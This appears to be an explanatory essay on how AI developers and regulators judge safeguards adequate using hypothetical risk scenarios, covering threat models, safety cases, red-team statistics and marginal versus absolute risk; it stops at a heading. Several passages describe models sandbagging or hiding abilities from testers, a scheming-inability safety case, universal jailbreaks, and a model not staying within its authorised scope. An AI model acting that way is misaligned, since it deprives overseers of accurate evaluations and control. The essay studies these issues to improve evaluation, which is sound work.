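# Judging AI systems adequate on hypothetical scenarios when the threat model is unsettled

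## What an adequacy claim, a scenario and a threat model are

An adequacy claim is a statement that an AI system, a safeguard or a body of evidence is good enough for a named decision, such as releasing a model to the public or keeping it in service. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models make such claims under their own published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a research non-profit's comparison of twelve of these policies, gives the usual wording. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model above its "High" capability threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Anthropic intends its safeguards to bring risk to "acceptable levels". California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

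Words like "sufficient" and "acceptable" mean little until someone specifies the attacker and the use. Developers and evaluators usually imagine an attacker with certain skills, or a job the model will do, and build tests around that. The claim that a system is adequate then rests on the imagined case, often without anyone having established who would attack, by what route, or how customers will use the system.

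Adequacy claims can be about different things. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that safeguards keep the expected large-scale harm from an AI assistant below some threshold T. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a claim about the analysis itself, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". A finding that a system is inadequate is the same kind of claim and needs the same support.

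### Threat model, risk scenario and concept of use

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm with an AI system, by what route, and with what resources. A risk scenario is an instance of a threat model with the actor, target, steps and time frame filled in. This distinction follows *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), which illustrates it with examples from cybersecurity. In one threat model, AI enables security experts to build weapons that previously only states could build. A scenario under that threat model is that one such expert writes malware on par with Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and attacks a nuclear reactor out of personal resentment. In another threat model, developers with no security background produce attack tools. The matching scenario is that a talented developer uses language models to write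 ransomware quickly and sells it to several criminals.

Only the scenario is specific enough to test, but evaluators are concerned with the whole threat model, which contains more scenarios than anyone will run. Gekker and colleagues accept that evaluators often cannot list every threat model beforehand, and advise them to start with some and refine the list as they go. An unmodelled route is a way to the harm that none of the chosen scenarios contains.

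A concept of use, called an operational concept in military testing, describes who will operate a system, for what purpose, where and under what limits. The same model may answer questions in a billing office or hold a company's passwords and run commands on its servers. These are different concepts of use, and a tester cannot apply results from one to the other without further argument.

### The chain from test to verdict

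Gekker and colleagues give an example of how a test result becomes a verdict. An official must decide whether to allow a model to be deployed, and worries that software developers without security training might use it to attack critical infrastructure. The official considers only the coming year, one jurisdiction, and people who work for the infrastructure operators. The evaluators decide that such an employee would most lack the ability to do lateral movement, which means getting from one machine in a network to more important ones. They set the limit at code that spreads and does damage in 10% of attempts. Suppose the model's code does this in 4% of attempts, which is below the limit.

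| Link | In the example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A model attempts a task | It writes code that crosses a test network and wipes a server in 4 of 100 runs | The testers brought out the model's best performance |
| The task stands for a step in an attack | Moving through a utility's internal network | The test network has the defences that real utilities have |
| The step belongs to a scenario | A developer at the utility attacks the employer within a year | Lateral movement is what this person cannot manage alone |
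| The scenario stands for a threat | People without security training attack infrastructure with AI help | Other such people have no easier route |
| The verdict concerns the threat | The model is safe enough to deploy | The risk that remains is acceptable |

A false assumption at any link breaks the argument, even if the test was flawless. An unsettled threat model mostly weakens the link between the scenario and the threat. Gekker and colleagues leave external reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target from outside, off their list of critical abilities because an employee already knows the target. An outsider may not have that knowledge. A model excellent at reconnaissance but poor at lateral movement would pass the test, and the official would have learned nothing about outsiders.

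The exercise in the test network is a proxy task, a safe task that evaluators use in place of the dangerous one. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) ask that performance on the proxy correlate with the real ability, and expect developers to support this with expert opinion or experiments on people of known skill. In cybersecurity the usual proxies are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a target system. Graders like them because the solver either finds the string or does not. But they capture only limited aspects of real attacks, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

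Elicitation is evaluators' effort to bring out a model's best performance. They rewrite prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on worked examples. If they stop too early, the score understates the model's ability. A model might also, in theory, underperform on purpose, which Goemans and colleagues call sandbagging. How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to match what the relevant adversaries would realistically achieve with their resources. This is sound advice, but it requires knowing who those adversaries are. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, illustrates the difficulty by asking whether evaluators should allow the model five attempts at a task or a hundred. An attacker with enough time and money could make a hundred attempts.

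*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) runs the chain on a fuller scale. It starts from detailed attack scenarios, including a ransomware attack, and pairs the factors in each scenario with a benchmark. It generally pairs factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools with Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and factors that involve exploiting live systems with BountyBench, which contains 40 real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programmes. The hardest task a model solves is the measure of its ability. On Cybench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 20% and Claude 4.5 scored 60%, so the input to the risk estimate can change a good deal between model generations. Pairing a benchmark with an attack step still requires a judgement that the benchmark is relevant, and a higher score does not confirm that judgement.

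Developers can set out the whole chain in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries already use safety cases. Goemans and colleagues divide a broad claim into narrower ones until a test result can support each one, and they state the connecting assumptions as claims too. They also list defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine a step of the argument if true. One is that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks at which the model does badly.

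The same links apply to an alarming result. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separates capability from realised harm, which also depends on the deployment environment, the user's intent and any filter on the model's output. If the model in the example had wiped the server in every run, the official would still need reason to think that an employee could and would do the same at a real utility.

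### Why the scenarios are hypothetical

Past events would be better evidence than hypothetical scenarios, but there are few or none for the gravest harms. According to METR, OpenAI reserves its "Critical" threshold for capabilities that could open a new route to severe harm with "no ready precedent", so there can be no record of past cases. Security specialists compile their catalogues of attacker behaviour from incidents, but Zhang points out that evaluators of new AI harms have to reason about adversaries who "have not yet acted".

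No one can run a full trial of a biological attack, because it would be a crime and possibly a disaster. The nearest substitute is what the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation, in which novices work through a core sequence of steps, some with the model and some without. The difference in success between the groups is the uplift, or how much the AI system improves a person's success compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Legal and safety limits mean that even these simulations must rely on proxies. The simulations also make some things too easy, since the organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find.

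General-purpose language models are also difficult to test because they have no single intended use, and customers keep finding new uses after release. Testers must therefore choose some uses and leave out the rest. The maker of a railway signal, by contrast, knows what the signal is for and which line it will be installed on.

### Well evidenced, disputed, not yet worked out

Some scenarios are much less hypothetical than others, and this depends on the condition of the threat model behind them.

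There is good evidence for the threat model in which criminals use AI to help them break into computers. In September 2026 Anthropic published an account of misuse it had disrupted since the previous December. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) describes one of the cases, in which a hacking group allegedly used AI to build a system that detected when security software had flagged its malware and rewrote the code until it was no longer flagged. Anthropic's account shows that such attackers exist and find the models useful. It is a poor guide to how common such attacks are, because it is the company's own and covers only what the company caught.

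The novice who makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help is a disputed case. How much the chatbot's help matters depends largely on the bottleneck, the step in a harmful process that most limits success. Zhang describes a March 2026 study in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. That result is serious if novices fail because they lack knowledge, but it may matter much less if they fail at the laboratory bench or cannot get the materials. The Frontier Model Forum gives bench skill as an example of a bottleneck experts might identify, and concedes that evaluators can pick the wrong one.

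Incidents help only to a limited extent here, because intent is hard to judge in biology. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The researchers wanted to study changes that would make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic acknowledged that the work could have led to better vaccines. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military institute.

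Some threats have no threat model developed enough to dispute. Goemans and colleagues give the example of AI-enabled cyberattacks that resemble no known attack. For conventional attacks, developers can list the likely actors, methods and targets and test the AI model against them. For new forms of attack, they may be unable to foresee what to list. Goemans and colleagues instead propose watching for such attacks after release and revising the safety case when one appears, but they acknowledge that the harm could occur before developers respond.

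A threat model is unsettled if experts dispute its actors, routes or bottlenecks, or if nobody has worked them out. The label applies to a particular threat model, not to a whole field such as cybersecurity, as the two hacking examples show.

### Unknown attackers and undecided uses

Evaluators can lack two different pieces of information: who would attack the system and how people will use it.

Many published policies don't specify the attacker. Zhang searched the policies of twelve developers, as they stood in April 2026, for descriptions of the people they guard against in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Magic, a company that builds coding models, gave one of the most specific descriptions, a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Other developers wrote only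 "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker in either area. A detailed profile can still be wrong. Clymer and colleagues define their novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count only attempts that take more than two weeks. They stipulated those figures for a hypothetical developer, but the figures are specific enough for a critic to dispute, unlike "well-resourced".

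If it is undecided how a model will be used, the concept of use is missing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different protections for models in research, in internal deployment and in external deployment. A safeguard that is sufficient in a sealed research environment may fail once the public can use the model. Goemans and colleagues want a safety case to specify whether release will be staged or worldwide, and whether users will reach the model through the developer's servers or download it. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. An evaluator who does not know whether customers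 will ask one question or hold a long exchange cannot tell which test is relevant.

Uncertainty about who would attack a system and uncertainty about how it will be used can each occur without the other. A bank that uses a model only to sort customers' letters knows the use exactly but may have no idea who would try to manipulate it. The two also have different remedies. A developer has to find out who would attack from incidents, experiments or people who study such groups. How a system will be used is partly a decision. An agency that buys a model can write down a concept of use, hold its staff to it and test the model in that use. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download gives up this control, and more testing will not restore it.

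Whether hypothetical scenarios are good enough therefore depends on the claim they are used to support. "These novices did no better at this task with the model than without it" holds even if nothing is known about attackers, because it concerns only the people in the study. "Nobody could use this model to cause mass casualties" requires a threat model with almost no gaps. Most of the claims on which developers and regulators act lie between these two. For each, one can ask whether it still holds if the attacker is unknown or the use undecided and, if not, what evidence would close the gap.

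## Wording a claim that scenarios can support

A claim's form determines how much it depends on the threat model. To support the claim that a system can do X, an evaluator only has to watch the system do it, but the claim that it cannot do X has to account for every method an attacker might try. A developer can also make the claim conditional, compare the system with what others already offer, or leave the question open and protect the system anyway.

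| Form of claim | What the claimant must know about the threat |
|---|---|
| "The system can do X" | Nothing, to establish X itself. To call X dangerous, a route from X to harm |
| "The system cannot do X" | What the most capable relevant attacker could get out of the system, by any route |
| "If assumptions A to D hold, risk is below T" | Who attacks, how, how often and with what damage |
| "The system adds little to what others already offer" (marginal) | What attackers would use if this system did not exist |
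| "Risk would be low if everyone did this" (absolute) | The combined risk from all systems, under protections other developers may not adopt |
| "We cannot rule X out, so we protect as if it were true" | Enough about the route to choose the protections |

Goemans and colleagues define the inability claim as the claim that the system cannot do X "even absent any safeguards". If the developer relies on filters or account bans to stop the attacker, it is making what Goemans and colleagues call a control claim and must test those safeguards as well. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, warns that a document that reports only results with safeguards on may lead readers to credit the model with safety that comes from the system around it.

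### Showing an ability and ruling it out

One success is enough to show an ability. A model that breaks into a test server without having seen the solution can break into that server, even if it fails on later attempts. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have written poor prompts or picked scenarios that didn't test what it does well. According to Samadi, OpenAI's framework treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability, because new techniques may later bring out more.

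Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a run of harmless answers is worth. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at a dangerous rate p or at half that rate, which the evaluator would accept. The evaluator sends n prompts and sees no harm. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable:

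L = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

A ratio of 1 is no evidence, and a ratio near 0 is strong reassurance. With 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, and a dangerous rate of 1%, the ratio is about 0.07. At a rate of 0.1%, it is 0.77, and the evaluator has learned very little. Even 100,000 harmless answers cannot halve the odds that the model is dangerous if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

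Clean results are therefore good evidence against common harms and poor evidence against rare ones. Kaur adds that, at a rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. At that rate, a dangerous model should produce about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing only one also counts in the model's favour. If the question is whether the model can produce the harmful output by any method, a reproduced success is strong evidence that it can, while a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't, however many prompts were used.

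Better testers can improve on this. In an example with invented rates, Kaur supposes a red team (people hired to attack the system) that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. When the dangerous rate is 0.1%, a single failed campaign by this team provides about as much evidence as 4,400 harmless answers from a fixed test set. If the team also succeeds against 90% of acceptable models, its failure provides no evidence. The two rates are hard to find out, since the team would first have to try its methods on models already known to be dangerous.

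All these figures apply only to the routes the testers chose. Testers run no trials on a route they haven't modelled, so no number of clean results on the other routes puts a limit on the risk from it.

### The case against upper bounds

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the fullest argument that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do. Its best example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a type of memory error. A later project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps. The model then exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when allowed several. An official could not have known from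 the first result that 5% was far below what the model could do.

They argue that this problem is general, because testers have no principled way to know when they have brought out a model's best performance. A model that narrowly fails every part of a task might still learn the missing parts from material a user puts in the prompt. Testers may also fail to think of the right tasks. For instance, a language model trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that the people writing the threat models would miss.

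Misuse is a partial exception. The testers need to find only what human attackers could get the model to do, not everything it could do. If they are reliably better at this than the attackers, their failure to get dangerous behavior from the model is evidence that attackers would fail too. They can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model specifically for the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators are reliably better than attackers today, and they expect evaluators to have the most trouble matching attackers backed by states.

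They allow no such exception for a model acting on its own. It might use abilities that its testers never found or that it deliberately hid during the test.

### A conditional claim worked through

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues avoids part of this objection by claiming less. It assumes that the assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer does not need to show that the assistant lacks dangerous capabilities. The developer claims that risk stays below a threshold T because the only serious risk comes from novices following one known pathway, the safeguards keep the risk along that pathway below T, and the developer will keep the safeguards in place.

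To put a figure on the risk, the developer estimates expected harm per year:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after an attacker has spent time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to persist. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

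Safeguards reduce this risk by slowing attackers down. Suppose a novice would need 30 days to put a set of harmful questions to an unprotected assistant, and the red team finds that evading the safeguards for the same questions takes another 90 days. The novice then needs 120 days to have the same chance of success, and many novices will give up before then. The red team's results go directly into the formula, but experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how long attackers will persist.

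The case also has a time limit. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if someone discovers a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for any question. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so they have the developer promise to correct any problem within one month. They say that the one-month figure is arbitrary and that the model's inputs are highly uncertain. The developer then has to show that it will find and close holes before an attacker can finish, rather than that the safeguards have none. This works for attacks that take months to prepare, but they leave open the problem of attacks that need only a few requests.

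Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is bolder, because it does claim inability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument. To cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, a model would need to understand its own situation and be as good as the best humans at avoiding detection. The company's tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, so the safety case concludes that it cannot cause such harm.

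The reviewers found that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims, such as that the model does not reliably show the behaviour these tests measure, but weak support to the claim that it would lack the abilities in deployment. They also objected to the first premise. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone having to avoid detection.

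The top claim was also poorly worded. The company did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. They could not tell whether the case supported a decision to deploy the model or was research. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and did not explain what would make the claim lapse. A claim with these gaps is hard to refute but of little use to someone who has to make a decision.

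### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides disagree less about misuse by novices than their conclusions suggest. Barnett and Thiergart want evaluators who can outperform attackers. Clymer and colleagues include almost the same condition in their safety case, which requires red team members to be more competent than individual novices, but only on average. One unusually able attacker who publishes a jailbreak can help all the others, so the safety case also has the red team search the internet and black markets for new methods after release.

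They disagree more sharply about whether anyone can list the routes to harm. The example safety case relies on expert assessment for its claim that only one pathway matters. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important routes. Goemans and colleagues partly answer this by proposing to test the easiest routes, meaning those that need the least sophisticated abilities. If the model cannot help with these, it probably cannot help with harder ones. This is reasonable as long as what is easy for people is also easy for models, but a model with unusual strengths could fail the easy tasks and still succeed by a route that people find difficult.

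The disagreement is greatest over models that might act against their developers. Google DeepMind treats poor test results as evidence that a model lacks an ability. Barnett and Thiergart hold that more tests of the same kind cannot establish that the ability is missing, because the model may be hiding what it can do.

The conditional claim is defensible when attackers are novices, attacks take months, and the developer controls access to the model. Barnett and Thiergart have the stronger argument when the weights are public or the attacker is a state, because the testers then have no clear advantage over the attackers they represent.

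### Marginal and absolute risk

The same formula shows why two honest claims about one system can sound contradictory. In an invented example, attackers make ten attempts a year, each success kills 1,000 people, and 1% of attempts succeed without AI. Expected deaths are then 100 a year. If an assistant raises the success rate to 1.5%, expected deaths rise to 150 a year, so the marginal risk from the assistant is 50 deaths a year and the absolute risk is 150.

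Suppose a second company releases an equally capable assistant. Attackers gain nothing from having both, so the second company can truthfully say that its product adds no risk. Once both products are on sale, the first company can say the same, even though 50 more people are expected to die each year than if neither product existed. The marginal claim may be a fair answer for a company deciding whether its own release makes things worse, but a regulator responsible for the whole industry needs the absolute figure.

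Each claim also depends on the threat model in a different way. A developer who claims that a system adds little must know what attackers would use instead, which is difficult if nobody knows who the attackers are. The formula also holds the number of attempts fixed, so it leaves out people who would try an attack only because AI had made it easier.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it separated the protections it plans to adopt whatever others do from a more ambitious set that it believes would manage the risks adequately if the whole industry adopted them. A claim based on the second set assumes industry-wide adoption that has not yet happened, so it is not evidence that the risk is low today.

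### When the finding is "inadequate"

An unsettled threat model weakens an alarming finding as much as a reassuring one. To say that safeguards against biological misuse are inadequate, an evaluator has to assume that some attacker could get past them and that the model's answers would remove that attacker's main obstacle. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts still debate whether AI mainly helps people who already have expertise or enables novices. Evaluators also tend to test one tool at a time, though a real project might combine several. The report concludes that it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

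Anthropic describes the same difficulty as a developer. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly from those tests that the risk is low, but it can't argue strongly from them that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time the trial ended.

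Sceptics complain, with some reason, that speculative threats can justify any restriction when the threat model is unsettled. A restriction seems justified if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the harm's size and by the share the restriction would prevent. If the imagined harm is large enough, a tiny probability will do, and if nobody has worked out the threat model, nobody can show that the probability is too small, so a vaguer threat makes the restriction harder to lift. Even Clymer and colleagues, who favour cautious assumptions, warn that overly conservative evaluations can end up "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason.

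But a developer can exploit the same vagueness by treating the lack of a real, demonstrated attack as proof of safety. Ignorance about the threat supports neither side, so someone has to decide who carries the burden of proof, and should say so openly. A regulator who imposes a precaution can answer much of the complaint by naming what is new about this model, the route to harm that causes concern, and the evidence that would end the restriction.

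### "We cannot rule it out"

Developers have used the precautionary form repeatedly since 2025. Early that year, in a passage that Clymer and colleagues quote, Anthropic said there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger protections, known as ASL-3. It applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These protections mainly address chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with modest resources and expertise, and they include classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic later explained that it applies the protections when a model has clearly approached a threshold and the company cannot tell whether the model has passed it.

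This worked partly because the precaution was affordable. Anthropic says it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but that the protections it once foresaw for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It also found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act. "We cannot rule it out" may persuade a company to protect its own model, but it is much less persuasive to a competitor who would have to pay for the same protections.

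OpenAI has taken a similar approach in cybersecurity. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), it treated a launch as "High" in that field for the first time, as a precaution. A precautionary rating carries the same label as a finding that the model has High capability, though it means something different. Samadi points to an earlier example of a label hiding a qualification. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "Medium" for persuasion, although the text version had only "marginally" crossed the threshold and the voice version was rated low.

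A stronger case came in August, when Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. As Samadi described the company's framework in March, a High rating calls for safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also calls for them during development. Doubt about whether Astra had reached Critical therefore limited what OpenAI's own staff could do with the model.

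On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). The August statement required only that OpenAI had failed to rule out that level, whereas the September designation needed evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. A claim that Astra was below the Critical level would have been the hardest of the three to support, because no list of past attacks can cover an unprecedented route.

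In a later case, OpenAI delayed a model because of a failure it had observed. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI wrote that it holds back models such as this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that it now uses safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. OpenAI did not need an imagined attacker to justify the delay, though it would need a threat model to say how much harm the failure could cause.

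### One claim rewritten

Consider the sentence "Our safeguards are adequate to prevent criminal misuse of the model." It does not identify the criminals, the crime or the decision it is meant to support, and it has no end date. With invented figures, a developer could replace it with this:

> We will keep the model available through our own servers until 31 March 2027. We estimate that until then it will add less than $5 million a year to expected losses from ransomware attacks by people who have little or no security experience and less than $30,000 to spend. That increase is measured against the losses they could cause with other tools. The estimate holds only if our red team is better than these attackers at evading the safeguards, the safeguards stay on, and we fix any universal jailbreak within one month. We have not assessed experienced criminals, states or stolen copies of the model.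 We will withdraw the claim early if we give the model new tools or learn of an attack by a route we did not test.

The $5 million would still rest largely on expert judgement, but a critic could now dispute it or point to an attacker the developer left out. A regulator who thinks the safeguards inadequate should also say which attackers would get past them, what loss would follow, and when the finding will come up for review.

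## Choosing scenarios when the attacker is unknown or the use is undecided

A developer who promises that a model will add little to ransomware losses caused by novices has chosen novices as the attackers and left out others. If nobody knows who will attack, evaluators can work through the possibilities in an order that other people can check. An undecided use needs different treatment because someone will eventually choose the use.

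### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code covers "systemic" risks, which arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market.

Under Measure 2.1, a company that signs the Code lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It considers incidents, near misses and what it knows about similar models. The list always includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under Measure 2.2, the company writes scenarios for each risk. Under Measure 3.3, it builds on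 those scenarios to model the risk, specifying the pathways to harm.

The company decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as both are "appropriate". Some flexibility is reasonable, since a narrow risk may need only one good scenario and cybersecurity may need a dozen. But a company could write one vague scenario for each risk and argue that it had complied.

The Commission was more specific about people who might steal a model. A company's security must account for a team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million to spend on the operation, and no existing access to the company. For misuse, testers must match the skill of the "misuse actors relevant to" each scenario, and the Commission leaves it to the company to describe those actors.

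Overlooking a scenario can also affect later models. The company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one if, among other conditions, it foresees no materially different scenario. The new model then needs no independent external evaluation for that risk. A company that missed a scenario the first time will probably miss it again, with fewer outsiders to point it out.

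### Building a set of misuse scenarios

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how developers can build threat models for cyberattacks. Most of the steps also apply to other kinds of misuse.

Evaluators who cannot name any attackers can still list types of attacker by skill and resources, recording each type's training, money, time, equipment and any access to the target. Amazon's policy, for instance, refers to a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. The list should include attackers the evaluators expect to leave out later. The Forum found that its members' policies focus on low-skilled attackers and generally do not discuss the most skilled and best-funded groups, though these may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's policy is a partial exception, because the highest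 of its four levels also covers a model that helps a well-resourced expert attack hardened targets.

Testing only the strongest attacker is not enough to support claims about uplift, because a model that is safe in expert hands may not be safe in a novice's. A state's hackers may gain almost nothing from a model because they can already do what it does, while a novice gains a great deal. Evaluators who find little uplift among experts have therefore learned nothing about novices, and vice versa.

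Next, evaluators list outcomes, starting with the worst. They can draw on past disasters, such as the Morris Worm of 1988 and the NotPetya malware of 2017, or consult experts and hold workshops. It helps to do this without looking at the list of attackers, because evaluators otherwise tend to write down only what familiar attackers have wanted before.

Evaluators then connect attackers to outcomes by writing down the steps in between. Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain. Evaluators can fill it in with the help of catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, which lists the tactics and techniques of known attackers. When an attacker has no apparent route to an outcome, the record should show whether anyone looked for one.

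Evaluators mark the step on each route that is likely to be hardest for that attacker. They can find it by tracing past incidents or holding tabletop exercises, in which specialists talk through an attack stage by stage. If the specialists disagree about which step is hardest, evaluators should mark and test both, because a majority vote would not settle the threat model.

There will usually be too many routes to test. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, uses nine scenarios for cyber misuse. Evaluators can cut the number by grouping routes that have the same type of attacker and the same bottleneck, then testing the easiest route in each group. This invented example is for a company that is about to sell access to a coding agent:

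| Attacker | Outcome | Likely bottleneck | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with less than $30,000 | Ransomware at a small firm | Writing malware that security software misses | Test |
| Novice with less than $30,000 | Ransomware at a school | Writing malware that security software misses | Leave out, because the test for the small firm covers it |
| Criminal group of ten professionals | Theft of a bank's customer records | Finding an unknown flaw in the bank's software | Test |
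| State agency | Years of spying on a ministry | Specialists disagree | Leave out, because the testers cannot imitate a state's hackers |
| Anyone | An attack unlike any so far | Nobody has worked it out | No scenario. Explore the model freely and watch for incidents |

The reason for leaving out a scenario determines what the company may claim. It can still say that the model is safe enough with respect to novices who attack schools, because the test on a small firm also represents schools, but it can't make any claim about states, because no test represents them. A reader who sees a list of omitted scenarios without the reasons can't tell which ones the claim still covers.

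Even a careful set of scenarios will contain only routes that somebody thought of. The European Commission therefore also requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of the model's abilities. The Forum advises developers to revise their threat models, including the main assumptions, when new incident reports, threat intelligence or test results arrive.

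Evaluators might be tempted to drop a scenario after seeing an awkward result. Some developers prevent this by writing down their methods and scoring rules in advance. The Frontier Model Forum warns that evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it, so a rigid plan can also do harm. Evaluators could fix a flawed test openly by recording each change, its date and the reason for it.

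### Testing one step or the whole attack

Once evaluators have chosen a scenario, they can run a bottleneck test, which examines only the step they think is hardest, or a threat simulation, in which people or models attempt much of the attack. For bottleneck tests in cybersecurity, the Forum suggests testing whether a model gives significant uplift in planning attacks, finding a previously unknown vulnerability, developing complex malware or gaining wider privileges inside a system, and whether it can attack a well-defended target on its own.

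A hypothetical example shows why the bottleneck test depends more on the threat model. Suppose a novice must complete three independent steps to carry out an attack. Experts estimate the chances of success at 90%, 5% and 90%, so about 4% of attempts succeed. Evaluators test the second step and find that the AI model does not help with it. Even if the model made the other two steps certain, no more than 5% of attempts could succeed, so the evaluators have an upper limit for this route without testing those steps.

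Suppose instead that the experts were wrong, and the true chances are 10%, 50% and 90%. Without the model, 4.5% of attempts succeed, so the record of past attacks would look much the same. The model still doesn't help with the second step, and the evaluators get the same reassuring result. But if the model raises the chance at the first step from 10% to 80%, 36% of attempts succeed. Evaluators who simulated all three steps could have detected the increase without knowing which step was hardest.

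The Forum gives an example from biology. Experts agree that thinking up a new biological threat is a bottleneck, but a model that fails at this may still help in ways nobody tested. Attackers might pair it with a second model that is good at thinking up threats.

A wrongly chosen bottleneck can also cause a false alarm. If evaluators test a step that attackers already manage without AI, a model may do very well on it without adding to the danger. If a model gets past every bottleneck that experts can name, the Forum suggests precautionary safeguards or further tests, such as a simulation. It doesn't treat the result as proof that the model would enable an attack.

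Simulations still depend on the threat model, because someone has to choose the attacker, the target and the sequence of steps. An AI model that gives no help in one simulated attack might help in a slightly different one. Cybersecurity testers often use a cyber range, a practice network that imitates a real one. The Forum notes that such tests may have no defenders, which makes the attack easier than a real one.

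Small simulations can also miss real effects. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without a model and 10% succeed with it, which would double the number of successful attacks. By the standard formula, organisers need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 20 people in each group, they would expect one success without the model and two with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

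Bottleneck assessments also take far fewer resources than simulations. According to the Forum, a bottleneck assessment of a model close to a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulations take so many resources that the Forum suggests running them periodically, to measure the risk from AI in general, rather than for every release. Evaluators could sensibly use simulations to find out which step holds attackers back, and then run bottleneck assessments on each new model. Where nobody has run a simulation, evaluators should say whose judgement they relied on to choose the step.

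### Testing before the use is fixed

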